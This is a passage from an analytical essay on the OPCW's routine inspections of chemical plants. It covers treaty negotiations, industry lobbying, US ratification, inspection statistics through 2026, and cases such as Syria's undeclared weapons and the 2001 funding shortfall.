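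The OPCW was judging people who had challenged its findings, and it counted the damage to its credibility as one reason the breaches were serious. Its account of their motives therefore deserves some caution. The evidence from the USB drive is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

The OPCW had given Inspector A Highly Protected material to work on. The investigation began almost a year after he approached the professors, and only after the assessment had appeared online. An inspector could do the same with a firm's process diagram, and that leak might be harder to detect, because a buyer who wanted a trade secret would have no reason to publish it. The OPCW responded to the case with compulsory training for all staff, yearly signed statements that they understand their duties, and a review of its rules.

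Firms' secrets depend on the security of the OPCW's computers, which its own member governments may also have reason to attack. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had expelled four Russian intelligence officers that April, after catching them with hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters. Russia denied the accusation.

Under the policy, the OPCW's Office of Internal Oversight audits the confidentiality system and must stay separate from the staff who run it. The Director-General must report breaches and lost material to the Conference each year, but the policy does not require the report to include audit findings. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging how secure the files are.

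Firms also bear the cost of inspections. The UK government asks them to provide a lockable room, knowledgeable staff and lunches. If the inspectors want to analyze samples, they need about 20 square meters of laboratory space and may leave their instruments running overnight. American firms must report their costs to the Bureau of Industry and Security within 90 days, including staff time, legal fees and lost production. Those reports would be better evidence of the burden than the official guides, because the governments that publish the guides want firms to cooperate.

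### Does secrecy weaken verification?

Outsiders cannot check whether inspectors did their job at a plant, because the inspection reports are confidential and the inspected government can veto much of what the OPCW publishes. If inspectors missed something or were lenient with a powerful country, the public record might look the same as if they had done their job well.

Other member states can check a little more, because they can compare the declarations with their own trade records. But they do not routinely receive the inspection reports, so a suspicious government cannot read what the inspectors saw at the solvent plant.

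The Douma case shows how confidentiality can make it harder to settle doubts about inspectors. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, an account of the disputes over chemical attacks in Syria, describes how the investigations in that country led people to question whether OPCW inspectors could be trusted. The OPCW replied that Inspector A had not seen witness interviews, laboratory results or outside experts' assessments. Readers could study his leaked assessment, but they could not read the mission's whole confidential file and judge for themselves.

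Defenders of the secrecy rules usually argue that firms would not cooperate without them, and the chemical industry did press for protection during the negotiations. This claim is hard to test because no comparable system has inspected the same firms without such rules. But it is plausible for process details and customer lists. A firm that expected to lose them would have good reason to restrict access, provide poor records and lobby its government against the treaty, and inspectors would then learn less than they do now.

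This reply does not justify all of the secrecy. Publishing the number of uncertainties that inspectors have recorded in each country would not reveal any firm's recipe, but the Director-General needs a country's consent to publish its number. Keeping these numbers secret does more to protect governments from embarrassment than to protect firms from competitors. The Conference or the Executive Council could authorize their release without amending the treaty, but the governments with the worst numbers would have votes in the Conference and perhaps seats on the Council.

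## Trial inspections and how the chemical industry came to support the treaty

The chemical industry won many of its protections while the treaty was still a draft. Governments negotiated the text in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, which then had 40 member states, and disagreed for years about how much access foreign inspectors should have. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections on request that no government could refuse. The Soviet Union objected that these would be too intrusive and disrupt peaceful business.

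*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) recounts that in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections without a right of refusal, after Britain suggested a compromise. Under the compromise, a government could offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors take samples around a building instead of entering it. In February 1988 the Soviet Union formally proposed that countries try out the draft inspection rules on their own chemical plants.

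### Trial inspections

By the end of 1989, 18 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, Japan and Brazil, had reported the results of trial inspections to the Conference on Disarmament. India said it had also carried out a trial, and the conference's records list later reports from Egypt and New Zealand, which brings the total to at least 21. Taking part did not commit a government to anything, and Egypt never signed the treaty.

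In February 1989, officials from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency spent three days at a plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, that made chemicals usable in weapons. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reports that the owner, a subsidiary of the Dutch company Akzo, volunteered. The agency arranged the visit with the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main trade association of American chemical makers. The aims were to learn how to check whether a plant was making chemicals for weapons and to get firms used to official visits. The inspectors were all American, so the trial could not show how a firm would react to a team that included foreigners.

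Most countries chose plants that made or used Schedule 2 chemicals, and Bernauer lists the problems they ran into. One was deciding what counted as the facility, because many chemical plants use the same reactors and pipes for different products. A plant might make a listed chemical in March and something harmless in April. Inspectors also lacked suitable instruments, agreed ways to settle disputes, and a standard for judging what they had found. The trials suggested that checking a plant's records could reduce the need to take samples.

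Trials like these could show that an inspection method works at a plant whose managers want it to work, and how often it raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss a violation. In June 1989 West Germany tested a short spot check at a chemical plant and reported that a few hours were enough to prove "with a high degree of certainty" that nothing forbidden had taken place. To support that claim, the plant's managers would have had to hide a forbidden batch in some of the trials without telling the inspectors, but Bernauer's summary mentions no such test.

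British trials at military sites were harder in one respect, because the hosts had real secrets to protect. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that Britain held four such trials using random selective access, the method it now recommends to firms. Britain concluded that inspectors could do their job without learning anything they should not, even where the armed forces stored nuclear weapons. The trials are fairly good evidence that a host can protect its secrets, but weaker evidence that inspectors would find hidden weapons, since Britain was again inspecting itself.

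Britain also had a reason to make such inspections look manageable. Cooper (1990), who advised the British delegation, writes in *Inspections on Request* that negotiators had first thought of challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort. Countries had also begun testing the rules together by February 1991, when the Conference on Disarmament received a report on two joint practice challenge inspections.

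### What changed in the draft

Even perfect inspections of the plants subject to inspection under the 1989 draft would have left large gaps. Inspectors would have made routine visits to Schedule 2 plants, but Schedule 3 producers would only have had to report figures, and plants that made unlisted chemicals would have had no obligations. A firm could also have run an undeclared unit on a declared site.

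West Germany proposed to close part of the gap with "ad hoc checks". Each government would give the inspectorate a register of its larger chemical plants, and inspectors would visit randomly chosen plants for a few hours at short notice. Diplomats told Lewis that this could mean several thousand inspections a year, which they thought impractical. West Germany then proposed dropping irrelevant plants from the registers. Britain suggested instead that any member could request inspections of any site, civilian or military, up to a quota and without accusing anyone.

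The final treaty is closer to the German plan. It selects Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs by weighted random draw, and its yearly limit on inspections in each country addresses the fear of thousands of visits. The British proposal may survive in the provision that lets members propose plants for inspection. Unlike the German plan, the treaty gives firms five days' notice, which removes the surprise.

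The European chemical industry also got much of what it wanted. Its association, Cefic, said that ad hoc inspections should check only that a plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals, because a wider search would put more secrets at risk. Most Western governments wanted to include Schedules 2 and 3. The final rules for OCPFs focus on undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, which is much closer to Cefic's position.

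Firms strongly supported facility agreements too, but negotiating one for every plant would have been expensive. Greco describes a Swedish proposal to drop the agreements and inspect a much wider range of plants. The treaty adopted the proposal in part, keeping the agreements mainly for Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites.

It is hard to say how many of these changes came from the trials, because costs, industry lobbying and the end of the Cold War were also influencing the treaty text. The link is clearest where a trial dealt with a rule that negotiators were still writing. In February 1992, for instance, the Conference on Disarmament received an Australian report on a trial at a "Schedule 3/other relevant facility", the kind of plant that the earlier draft had left out. Negotiators finished the treaty that September.

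The trial inspections did not settle how much inspectors should rely on samples. In July 2006 the OPCW began an 18-month trial of sampling and analysis at Schedule 2 plants, 17 years after the first national reports raised the question.

### The Canberra conference and the industry's terms

Chemical companies came to the negotiations late, when a treaty suddenly looked possible. In October 1987 the CMA's board announced its support for a treaty. The association's members made about 90 percent of American chemicals, so its support mattered a lot in Washington. The CMA asked the US government to press for protection of trade secrets, opposed any expansion of the planned checks on industry, and said a foolproof system of routine inspections was not feasible. Cefic and its Japanese counterpart took similar positions.

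The industry made its largest public commitment at a conference in Canberra in September 1989. The United States and Australia had first planned the conference as a meeting about trade in the ingredients of chemical weapons. Many developing countries disliked this because they saw export controls as a way for rich countries to keep technology from them. In August, the Group of 21, a bloc of non-aligned states in the Geneva talks, warned against using the conference to promote such controls. By then, Australia had changed the theme to support for the treaty.

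Bernauer counts 66 governments at the meeting, and Hawke (1989), then Australia's prime minister, counted 65. Firms that made about 95 percent of the world's chemicals also sent representatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. In a joint statement, the firms condemned chemical warfare and promised to work with governments toward a ban. Industry delegates from Iran and Iraq joined the statement a year after the end of a war in which both countries were accused of using chemical weapons. Australia's chief industry delegate, Tom Reynolds, said the global industry had never made a joint statement before.

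The last obstacle was that developing countries worried a ban would slow their economic growth. The statement therefore called for a treaty that protected free trade in chemicals and the transfer of technology.

Firms had several reasons to cooperate. Investigators had linked European companies to Libya's recent attempts to make chemical weapons, and private sales had helped other countries acquire them. At Canberra the CMA announced a voluntary program under which 175 American firms would report suspicious orders to the government. If a treaty was coming anyway, the industry also had more to gain from helping to write it than fighting it. *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, dates the industry's active part in the talks from 1986.

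Trade was another reason. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written for the US Congress, found that the treaty could eventually loosen American export controls on trade with other members, and called this a strong incentive for the industry. Countries that stayed out also faced restrictions on buying and selling some chemicals. *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, a 1996 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the CMA backed the treaty because it had taken part in the talks and made sure that American business interests were safe. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, also attributed the industry's support to self-interest, but treated this as a mark against the treaty, suggesting that the association hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries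 like Iran.

Support was also stronger among large firms. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the paperwork to add only marginally to their workload, but to be a proportionately heavier burden for small companies. Large firms still worried about industrial espionage by inspectors from rival countries. The office thought inspections might add only marginally to this threat, because spies had many other ways to steal secrets. Firms still asked for an exemption from freedom of information requests and a simple way to claim compensation.

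### Ratification in the United States

The US Senate had to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority. President Bill Clinton's administration wanted a vote before 29 April 1997, when the treaty would enter into force with or without the United States. Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, and William Reinsch of the Commerce Department testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee two weeks before that deadline.

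On security, opponents argued that inspectors could not reliably detect cheating, that the most dangerous states would not join, and that the treaty's promise of cooperation in peaceful chemistry would help members such as Iran. The Heritage Foundation compared this promise to the Atoms for Peace program of the 1950s, which had spread nuclear technology. Their other main argument was that inspections would burden American business. Steve Forbes, a magazine publisher who had run for president, testified against the treaty.

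The CMA's support greatly weakened the second argument. The CMA represented 193 companies by then, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, a summary by supporters of the treaty. Remillard (1997) reported in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* that a senior CMA executive said senators acted surprised every time he tried to persuade them. The treaty's supporters also cited a poll in which 75 percent of respondents preferred a Senate candidate who backed ratification. The poll is weaker evidence because it came from one side of the campaign and asked about hypothetical candidates.

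The industry's support could not settle the security argument, which was the subject of much of the final bargaining. Clinton (1997) announced an agreement on the use of tear gas and on requiring warrants for involuntary searches of American businesses. Five disputed conditions remained for the full Senate to decide. One would have required the president to reject inspectors from countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism or spreading weapons. The Senate removed all five, and on 24 April it approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the minimum.

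Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, announced his support only that day, after Clinton had promised in writing to withdraw if other members used the treaty to help states acquire chemical weapons. This suggests that the industry's backing made a yes vote easier, but some of the last senators to decide also needed reassurance that the treaty would not spread chemical weapons. Without the industry's support, the treaty would probably have failed, since opponents could also have argued that it would harm the industry.

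### American conditions and the delay

The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the treaty. One forbids the government to let samples taken in the United States go to a foreign laboratory. This condition was meant to protect firms' formulas, but it made outside analysis harder. Two OPCW-designated laboratories must test any sample that leaves a plant, so the United States needed two of its own. In 2000 it had only the Army's laboratory in Maryland. The State Department chose a second that year, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, but it still had to pass the OPCW's tests.

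Congress went further in October 1998, when it passed the law implementing the treaty. The law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives governments no right to refuse. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology), the arms control researcher Amy Smithson accused Congress of weakening the treaty's verification provisions. No challenge inspection has tested this power, but the law gives other governments an excuse to claim the same exception.

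The law also gave American firms much of what they had asked for. It exempts confidential business information from freedom of information requests and lets firms sue the US government for some losses that inspectors cause.

American chemical plants stayed closed to inspectors for much longer than the treaty allowed. In 1997, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (later the Bureau of Industry and Security) told Congress that it had already tested draft declaration forms and revised them after comments from the CMA. But the government did not publish its final rules for industry, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), in the Federal Register until 30 December 1999. Inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000, about three years after the treaty took effect, although they had already been monitoring the destruction of American chemical weapons.

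The United States was breaking its obligations during this time, and inspectors were visiting firms in Europe and Japan but not their American competitors. The cause was slow domestic lawmaking rather than a dispute with another country. Even so, the delay shows that a powerful member can keep inspectors out of its industry for years and stay in the treaty.

### The industry's role in The Hague

The associations kept working with the OPCW after the treaty took effect. The International Council of Chemical Associations, a worldwide federation whose members account for over 90 percent of chemical sales, speaks at the OPCW's conferences. At the 2018 review conference, René van Sloten repeated the federation's "unwavering support" for the treaty's purpose (*Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, 2018). Government delegates can draw on the industry's advice when they discuss the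 rules for plant inspections in informal consultations known as the industry cluster.

The associations have no vote on proposed rules, so a firm that dislikes one still has to persuade its own government. Public statements of support are weak evidence of the industry's influence, because an industry whose views were ignored could also make them.

### The biological weapons protocol

A similar effort to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed without the support of industry or the American government. In 1995 the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and inspections. By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft. Governments would have declared their biodefense programs and certain laboratories and vaccine plants, and a new organization would have visited some of these sites at random.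 In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could rescue it, and the other countries did not go ahead on their own.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the trade association of the large drug companies, asked the Senate in 1997 to approve the chemical treaty. But it opposed routine and random visits under the biological protocol, though it would accept inspections where there was evidence of a violation. It feared that visitors would steal trade secrets and that unfounded suspicion could ruin a drug company's reputation.

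The drug industry's fear of losing secrets was more serious than the chemical industry's. A drop of solvent might show a competitor how the manufacturer runs its process, but the competitor would still have to build the plant. A few living cells from a drug company's production tank could be enough for a competitor to grow the company's strain.

Biological inspections would also have found less than chemical ones. A plant that diverts tonnes of a chemical leaves a gap between the material it takes in and the material it can account for, but a weapons maker can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial and sterilize the tanks before inspectors arrive. Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations and visits would still make cheating riskier and harder to hide. This is plausible, but trials at willing plants could not have settled the question either.

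The drug companies helped weaken the draft. In 1998 the Clinton administration publicly opposed random visits, in line with the industry's position, and the final text gave the host government a lot of control over what visitors could see.

The final rejection seems to have been more the government's decision than industry's. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefense projects, including one that built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and another that built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. The protocol's declarations and visits might have drawn attention to such work.

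European governments were ready to accept the protocol although their drug companies had similar secrets, so industry's objections were probably not decisive. The administration of George W. Bush was also skeptical of arms control in general, and later that year it announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia.

In 1997 the Clinton administration and the chemical companies both wanted the treaty, and federal law already required the United States to destroy its chemical weapons. In 2001 the Bush administration and the drug companies both disliked the protocol. Because government and industry agreed in both cases, neither case shows whether a willing government could impose inspections on an industry that opposed them, or whether a willing industry could win over a government that wanted to keep its own programs secret.

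## The inspection record since 1997

The biological protocol never took effect, so only the chemical treaty has an inspection record. Outsiders cannot read the inspection reports, but the OPCW publishes how many inspections it carries out each year and, in general terms, what its inspectors find. India and Britain also publish yearly tables for their own plants.

By the end of August 2025, inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference on the Middle East. They had also carried out 3,518 inspections of chemical weapons and the plants that once made them. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) adds 91 industry inspections between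 the Council's October 2025 session and 10 March 2026. The two industry counts add up to 4,982, but neither covers September 2025, so the true total was probably about 5,000.

These totals include every routine visit under Article VI, so a few of the "industry" inspections took place at government laboratories. Britain's only declared Schedule 1 facility, for example, is at the government's Porton Down laboratory.

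### Growth, a plateau and a slump

The OPCW's first 3,000 inspections took a little over 18 years, an average of about 164 a year. It completed the 3,000th in August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015). By then it was carrying out 241 a year, so it must have done far fewer in its early years.

The tables from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention and Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero go back to 1997 and show how differently the program grew in the two countries.

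| Period | India, industry inspections per year | Britain, industry inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 2003–2007 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 2008–2014 | 20.1 | 7.0 |
| 2015–2019 | 23.4 | 7.6 |
| 2020–2021 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 2022–2023 | 22.0 | 3.5 |

India had received 383 industry inspections by 18 June 2024, and Britain 172 by the end of 2025. Britain also had 55 visits to old chemical weapons and former weapons plants. Even counting those, it has averaged just under eight a year since 1997, somewhat below the "about ten" in the government's guide for firms.

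The OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW 2025) gives worldwide yearly totals from 2015. Later figures come from the Director-General's statements.

| Year | Industry inspections | Of these, with sampling and analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 11 |
| 2016 | 241 | 11 |
| 2017 | 241 | 10 |
| 2018 | 241 | 9 |
| 2019 | 241 | 6 |
| 2020 | 82 | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0 |
| 2022 | 160 | 0 |
| 2023 | 196 | 1 |
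| 2024 | 200 | 6 |
| 2025 | 200 | 6 |
| 2026 | 210 planned | |
| 2027 | 241 planned | |

The OPCW carried out 241 inspections in each of the five years before the pandemic because its members had set that number as a target in 2014. Meeting the target is good evidence that the OPCW had enough money and staff, and that enough countries let its inspectors in. It is weaker evidence that every country did, because the Secretariat could replace a blocked inspection with one elsewhere.

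The pandemic caused most of the slump after 2019. The OPCW carried out 918 inspections from 2020 to 2025, 528 fewer than if it had kept up 241 a year. That shortfall amounts to more than two years of work. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), the Secretariat has been returning to the old target in steps and should reach it in 2027.

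Inspectors now look unlikely to complete the 210 inspections planned for 2026. They had completed 45 by 10 March, slightly ahead of an even pace, but the Director-General warned the Council that the plan might not be feasible if security, travel costs and restrictions in several countries did not improve. The pause in operational activities from 1 December would also leave the plan unfinished unless inspectors worked faster than usual. At the end of October 2024 the Secretariat still had 25 of that year's 200 inspections to do, and in 2025 it carried out 46 after the Council's October session.

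### Where the inspectors go

| Category | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Share of sites visited in 2024 | Inspector days per visit in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 | 130 |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 11 | 200 |

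Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) make up almost nine-tenths of the sites and receive about two-thirds of the inspections. A Schedule 2 site can expect an inspection roughly every five years. Britain's government tells Schedule 2 firms in a guide to expect one every three to four years, so either British sites are inspected more often than most or the guide describes a period when inspections were more frequent.

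Inspectors also spent 820 days in 2024 on non-routine missions, such as those to Syria and Ukraine. That is about the time 100 OCPF inspections would take at eight days each. The Secretariat saves some money by sending one team to several sites on the same trip. It made 54 such trips in 2024, 42 of them within a single country.

China has the largest chemical industry and has received the largest number of inspections. It had its 500th industry inspection in November 2024, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024). That was over 10 percent of all industry inspections worldwide and an average of about 18 a year since 1997. India has had about 8 percent of the total and Britain between 3 and 4 percent. The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries, about half of the 80 that have sites open to inspection.

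### The dispute over which plants to visit

When members approve the budget each year, they decide how many inspections to carry out and how to divide them among the categories, because the Convention fixes neither. For years they disagreed, mostly about other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

Richer countries with long-established chemical industries generally wanted more OCPF inspections. They argued that some of these plants have equipment that can switch quickly between products. Such a plant might be closer to being able to make a nerve agent than a huge unit that has made the same Schedule 3 chemical for decades.

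Many developing countries replied that the schedules already ranked chemicals by danger and that inspections should follow the ranking, with OCPFs last. They also worried that, because chemical production was moving to Asia, a growing share of any extra inspections would probably fall on their firms and on National Authorities with few staff.

Principle and interest are hard to separate here. By the end of 2002, Britain had received 26 industry inspections and India 13. More OCPF inspections could look to Britain like a way to even out the load and to India like a new burden. Neither country had an OCPF inspection until 2003, although the treaty allowed them from 2000.

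The treaty requires a fair geographical spread, but that can mean at least two things. Suppose one country has ten OCPFs, another has 1,000, and the OPCW can afford ten visits. If each country gets five, a plant in the first country has a 50 percent chance of a visit, and a plant in the second has a 0.5 percent chance. If every plant has the same chance, all ten visits will go to the second country about nine times out of ten. Countries with few plants would prefer the second rule, and countries with many would prefer the first.

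Members also could not agree on how much weight to give their own proposals for sites to inspect. Letting governments nominate their rivals' plants would have made the random selection political.

The Secretariat therefore relied on its own methods. From 2008 it used a revised method that directed more inspections to plants with features relevant to chemical weapons. The Indian and British tables suggest that countries with large industries also began to receive a larger share of inspections.

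| Period | OCPF inspections in India | OCPF inspections in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 7 | 15 |
| 2008–2012 | 48 | 24 |

Some of this must come from the growth of India's industry and of the inspection program as a whole, but the change was abrupt. India had two OCPF inspections in 2007 and eight in 2008, while Britain went from six to five.

In July 2014 the Secretariat also changed how the draw treats mixed sites, which have plants in more than one category. If the British solvent maker also runs a unit that processes a Schedule 2 chemical, and inspectors visit that unit in March, the draw for OCPFs now counts the whole site as previously inspected. The firm is then less likely to be inspected again soon afterwards, which leaves more inspections for sites that inspectors have never visited.

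Members still argue about the details, though more quietly. In 2024 they held three rounds of consultations on industry inspections. The topics included how well the selection of OCPFs was working, how to choose and assess Schedule 2 sites, and whether to give more notice before an inspection.

### The chance of a visit

In 2025 inspectors visited 130 OCPFs, and the latest published number of OCPFs open to inspection is 4,441. That is an average chance of inspection of 2.9 percent a year, or about one in 34.

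A plant has a 97.1 percent chance of not being inspected in any one year. If each year's draw is independent, its chance of going ten years without an inspection is 0.971 to the tenth power, or about 74 percent, so its chance of at least one inspection in that time is about 26 percent. Even if all the extra inspections planned for 2027 went to OCPFs, the chance of an inspection would rise only to 3.9 percent a year and 32 percent over ten years.

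The weighting does not change the average, because raising one plant's chance of a visit lowers the chances of others. But it makes the simple figure wrong for almost any particular plant.

A site's chance of inspection probably depends most on its location. From 2016 to 2025, inspectors visited British OCPFs 40 times, while between 66 and 91 organizations a year declared large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals. If each organization had one site, and every site was large enough for inspection, a site that operated throughout had about a 41 percent chance of at least one visit, despite the pandemic. In a country with 1,200 sites, where the ceiling of 20 visits a year applies, the chance over ten years is at most about 15 percent. A plant in a country that inspectors cannot safely enter cannot be inspected until that changes.

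The Secretariat also gives more weight to sites that look more relevant to chemical weapons, based on what they make and how they are equipped. A plant with flexible equipment should therefore be more likely than average to be inspected, and the solvent maker probably less likely.

The assumption that each year is independent is also wrong, because the draw takes earlier visits into account. If the Secretariat never returned to a site within ten years, its 1,300 visits would reach 1,300 different plants, or 29 percent of the total instead of 26. The mixed-site rule has a similar effect. A plant that has never been inspected therefore has a slightly higher chance of a visit than the simple figure, and one inspected last year has a much lower chance.

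### What the inspections found

The OPCW recorded no uncertainties in 2024, meaning that no inspection ended with serious doubt about a site's compliance. Eleven of the 200 inspections led to an "issue requiring further attention", the middle grade. In 108 cases inspectors recommended that the government provide more information in its declarations. The British government reports that all the country's inspections in 2025 ended without unresolved issues, and that the OPCW praised the sites for "first-class co-operation". This is a government's account of its own firms, but it is consistent with the worldwide results.

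Three of the 137 OCPF inspections in 2024, about 2 percent, took place at plants that were open to inspection only because their declarations contained errors. If the same rate held for all 4,441 listed OCPFs, about 100 would be listed by mistake, although three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

In all three cases, the declarations wrongly listed a plant as inspectable. Routine inspections are much worse at catching omissions, because the Secretariat cannot select a site that is missing from the list. Inspectors might still notice an undeclared plant at a site they were already visiting.

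Many of the declarations behind the inspections are late or inconsistent. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that declared past activities did so on time. Exporters' and importers' figures did not match for 567 (70 percent) of the 807 declared transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and 89 countries were involved. Two countries can disagree about a shipment for innocent reasons, for example because it left one in December and reached the other in January. Mismatches are so common that one is weak evidence that anyone has diverted a chemical.

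From 2015 to 2025, only 61 of 2,123 industry inspections, or about 3 percent, included sampling and analysis. A clean result therefore usually rests on records, interviews and what inspectors could see.

The OPCW has never announced that a routine industry inspection found a chemical weapon. The value of that record as evidence depends on how well inspectors would recognize a violation. Suppose that eight of the 5,072 inspectable sites had been breaking the treaty throughout those 11 years. If inspectors picked sites at random and always recognized a violation, the chance that none of the 2,123 visits would detect one is about 3.5 percent. If they recognized only half of the violations they encountered, the chance rises to about 19 percent. The real chance could be higher, because OCPFs receive a smaller share of the visits than of the sites. The record is good evidence that violations at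 declared plants are uncommon, but it cannot rule out a few.

Routine inspections have also given governments little to quarrel about. No large power has had to decide whether to keep admitting inspectors after they reported a weapons program at one of its chemical firms.

### Programs that came to light in other ways

Critics can point out that the chemical weapons programs that caused alarm in recent years were exposed by means other than routine inspections. Syria, the clearest case, joined the Convention in 2013, declared its stockpile and let the OPCW supervise the destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. But the OPCW's Secretariat never accepted that the declaration was complete.

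The first doubts about Syria's declaration came from a special team that checked it, rather than from routine industry inspections. By November 2024 the team had visited Syria 28 times to interview people who had worked on the chemical weapons program and to collect samples. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research facilities and activities involving six previously undeclared chemical warfare agents. The team had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved only seven.

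Visits did help inspectors find signs of possible weapons production at two declared sites where Syria said there had been none, according to the OPCW's 2024 statement. But Syria did not answer their questions properly, and the OPCW could not make it.

Much more came out after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new government let the OPCW interview the program's former experts and visit places that had been closed to it. In January 2026 the government gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria had declared 26 sites and that more than 100 others may have been involved.

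*UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* (Guldogan, 2026) reported that the undeclared munitions found that May included aerial bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014.

The work in Syria was difficult even with a cooperative government. In August 2025, former experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. When inspectors reached the base in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors found what may have been pieces of them there.

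The nerve agents that Western governments attribute to Russia also came to light without routine inspections. In March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Investigators knew where to look because people had fallen ill. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Months earlier, the OPCW had verified that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile.

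The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning with a similar agent in 2020 and died in prison in 2024. In February 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain told the OPCW they had concluded from samples of his remains that he was poisoned with epibatidine, a lethal toxin first found in a South American frog. The Director-General replied that using any toxic chemical to kill someone violates the Convention. Routine inspections played no part in this case either.

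Some misuse falls outside the inspection system. OPCW-designated laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in grenade and soil samples that Ukraine collected near the front line. The Convention forbids using tear gas in warfare, but governments may keep it for policing without having to accept regular inspections of their stocks. Armed groups don't file declarations. In 2024 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the Islamic State had fired sulfur mustard at the Syrian town of Marea in 2015.

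Defenders of routine inspections reply that they are meant to check declared sites, not find hidden weapons. The British government calls them a confidence-building measure that helps show that states are meeting their obligations. Checking that a pesticide plant makes the pesticide it declared is useful even if it reveals nothing about a military base. The treaty provides challenge inspections for hidden sites, and members have chosen never to request one. This reply is fair, but it limits what the count of 5,000 inspections can show, since all of them could have been accurate while Syria kept its bombs.

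The other argument for the inspections is that they deter cheating. A large chemical plant would be a convenient place to make weapons because it already has reactors, trained staff and deliveries of raw materials. If inspectors may visit, a government that wants weapons must either risk being caught there or pay for a separate facility, which foreign intelligence agencies might notice. A plant's chance of being inspected is only about 3 percent a year, but a government caught making nerve agents in a commercial plant would lose far more than the plant.

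Syria is consistent with this argument but is weak evidence for it. The undeclared cylinders were at a military base, and the inspections in Syria that the Executive Council ordered in 2016 covered two sites of a government research center rather than commercial firms. But Syria built its program while it was outside the Convention, when no inspector could have visited its chemical companies, so fear of routine inspections cannot explain where it put the work. Better evidence would be a government that decided against using a declared plant because of the inspectors, but such a government would have little reason to admit it.

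## What happened to plant inspections in political and financial crises

The prospect of an inspection can deter a government only if it expects inspections to continue through crises. The OPCW has faced several since 1997. It ran short of cash in 2001, its members quarreled over chemical attacks in Syria and England, a pandemic kept its inspectors from traveling, and two of its members went to war. In 2026 it ran short of cash again, and the shortfall was much larger. Some of these crises kept inspectors out of chemical plants for years, while others had no visible effect on the total number of inspections.

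### The cash shortage of 2001–02

The OPCW planned 132 industry inspections for 2001 and carried out 75, or 57 percent. By late June 2002 it had completed 47 of the 132 planned for that year. These figures come from *Chemical Weapons* (2002), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government spending for the US Congress. With more money, the OPCW expected to carry out at most 11 inspections a month for the rest of 2002, so it would have finished the year with about 113 even if the money had arrived at the start of July.

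Inspections of chemical weapons and former weapons plants fell less. The OPCW completed 125 of the 161 it had planned for 2001, or 78 percent. States with chemical weapons must reimburse the OPCW for inspecting those weapons, but nobody reimburses it for inspecting commercial plants, so the Secretariat cut industry inspections when money was short.

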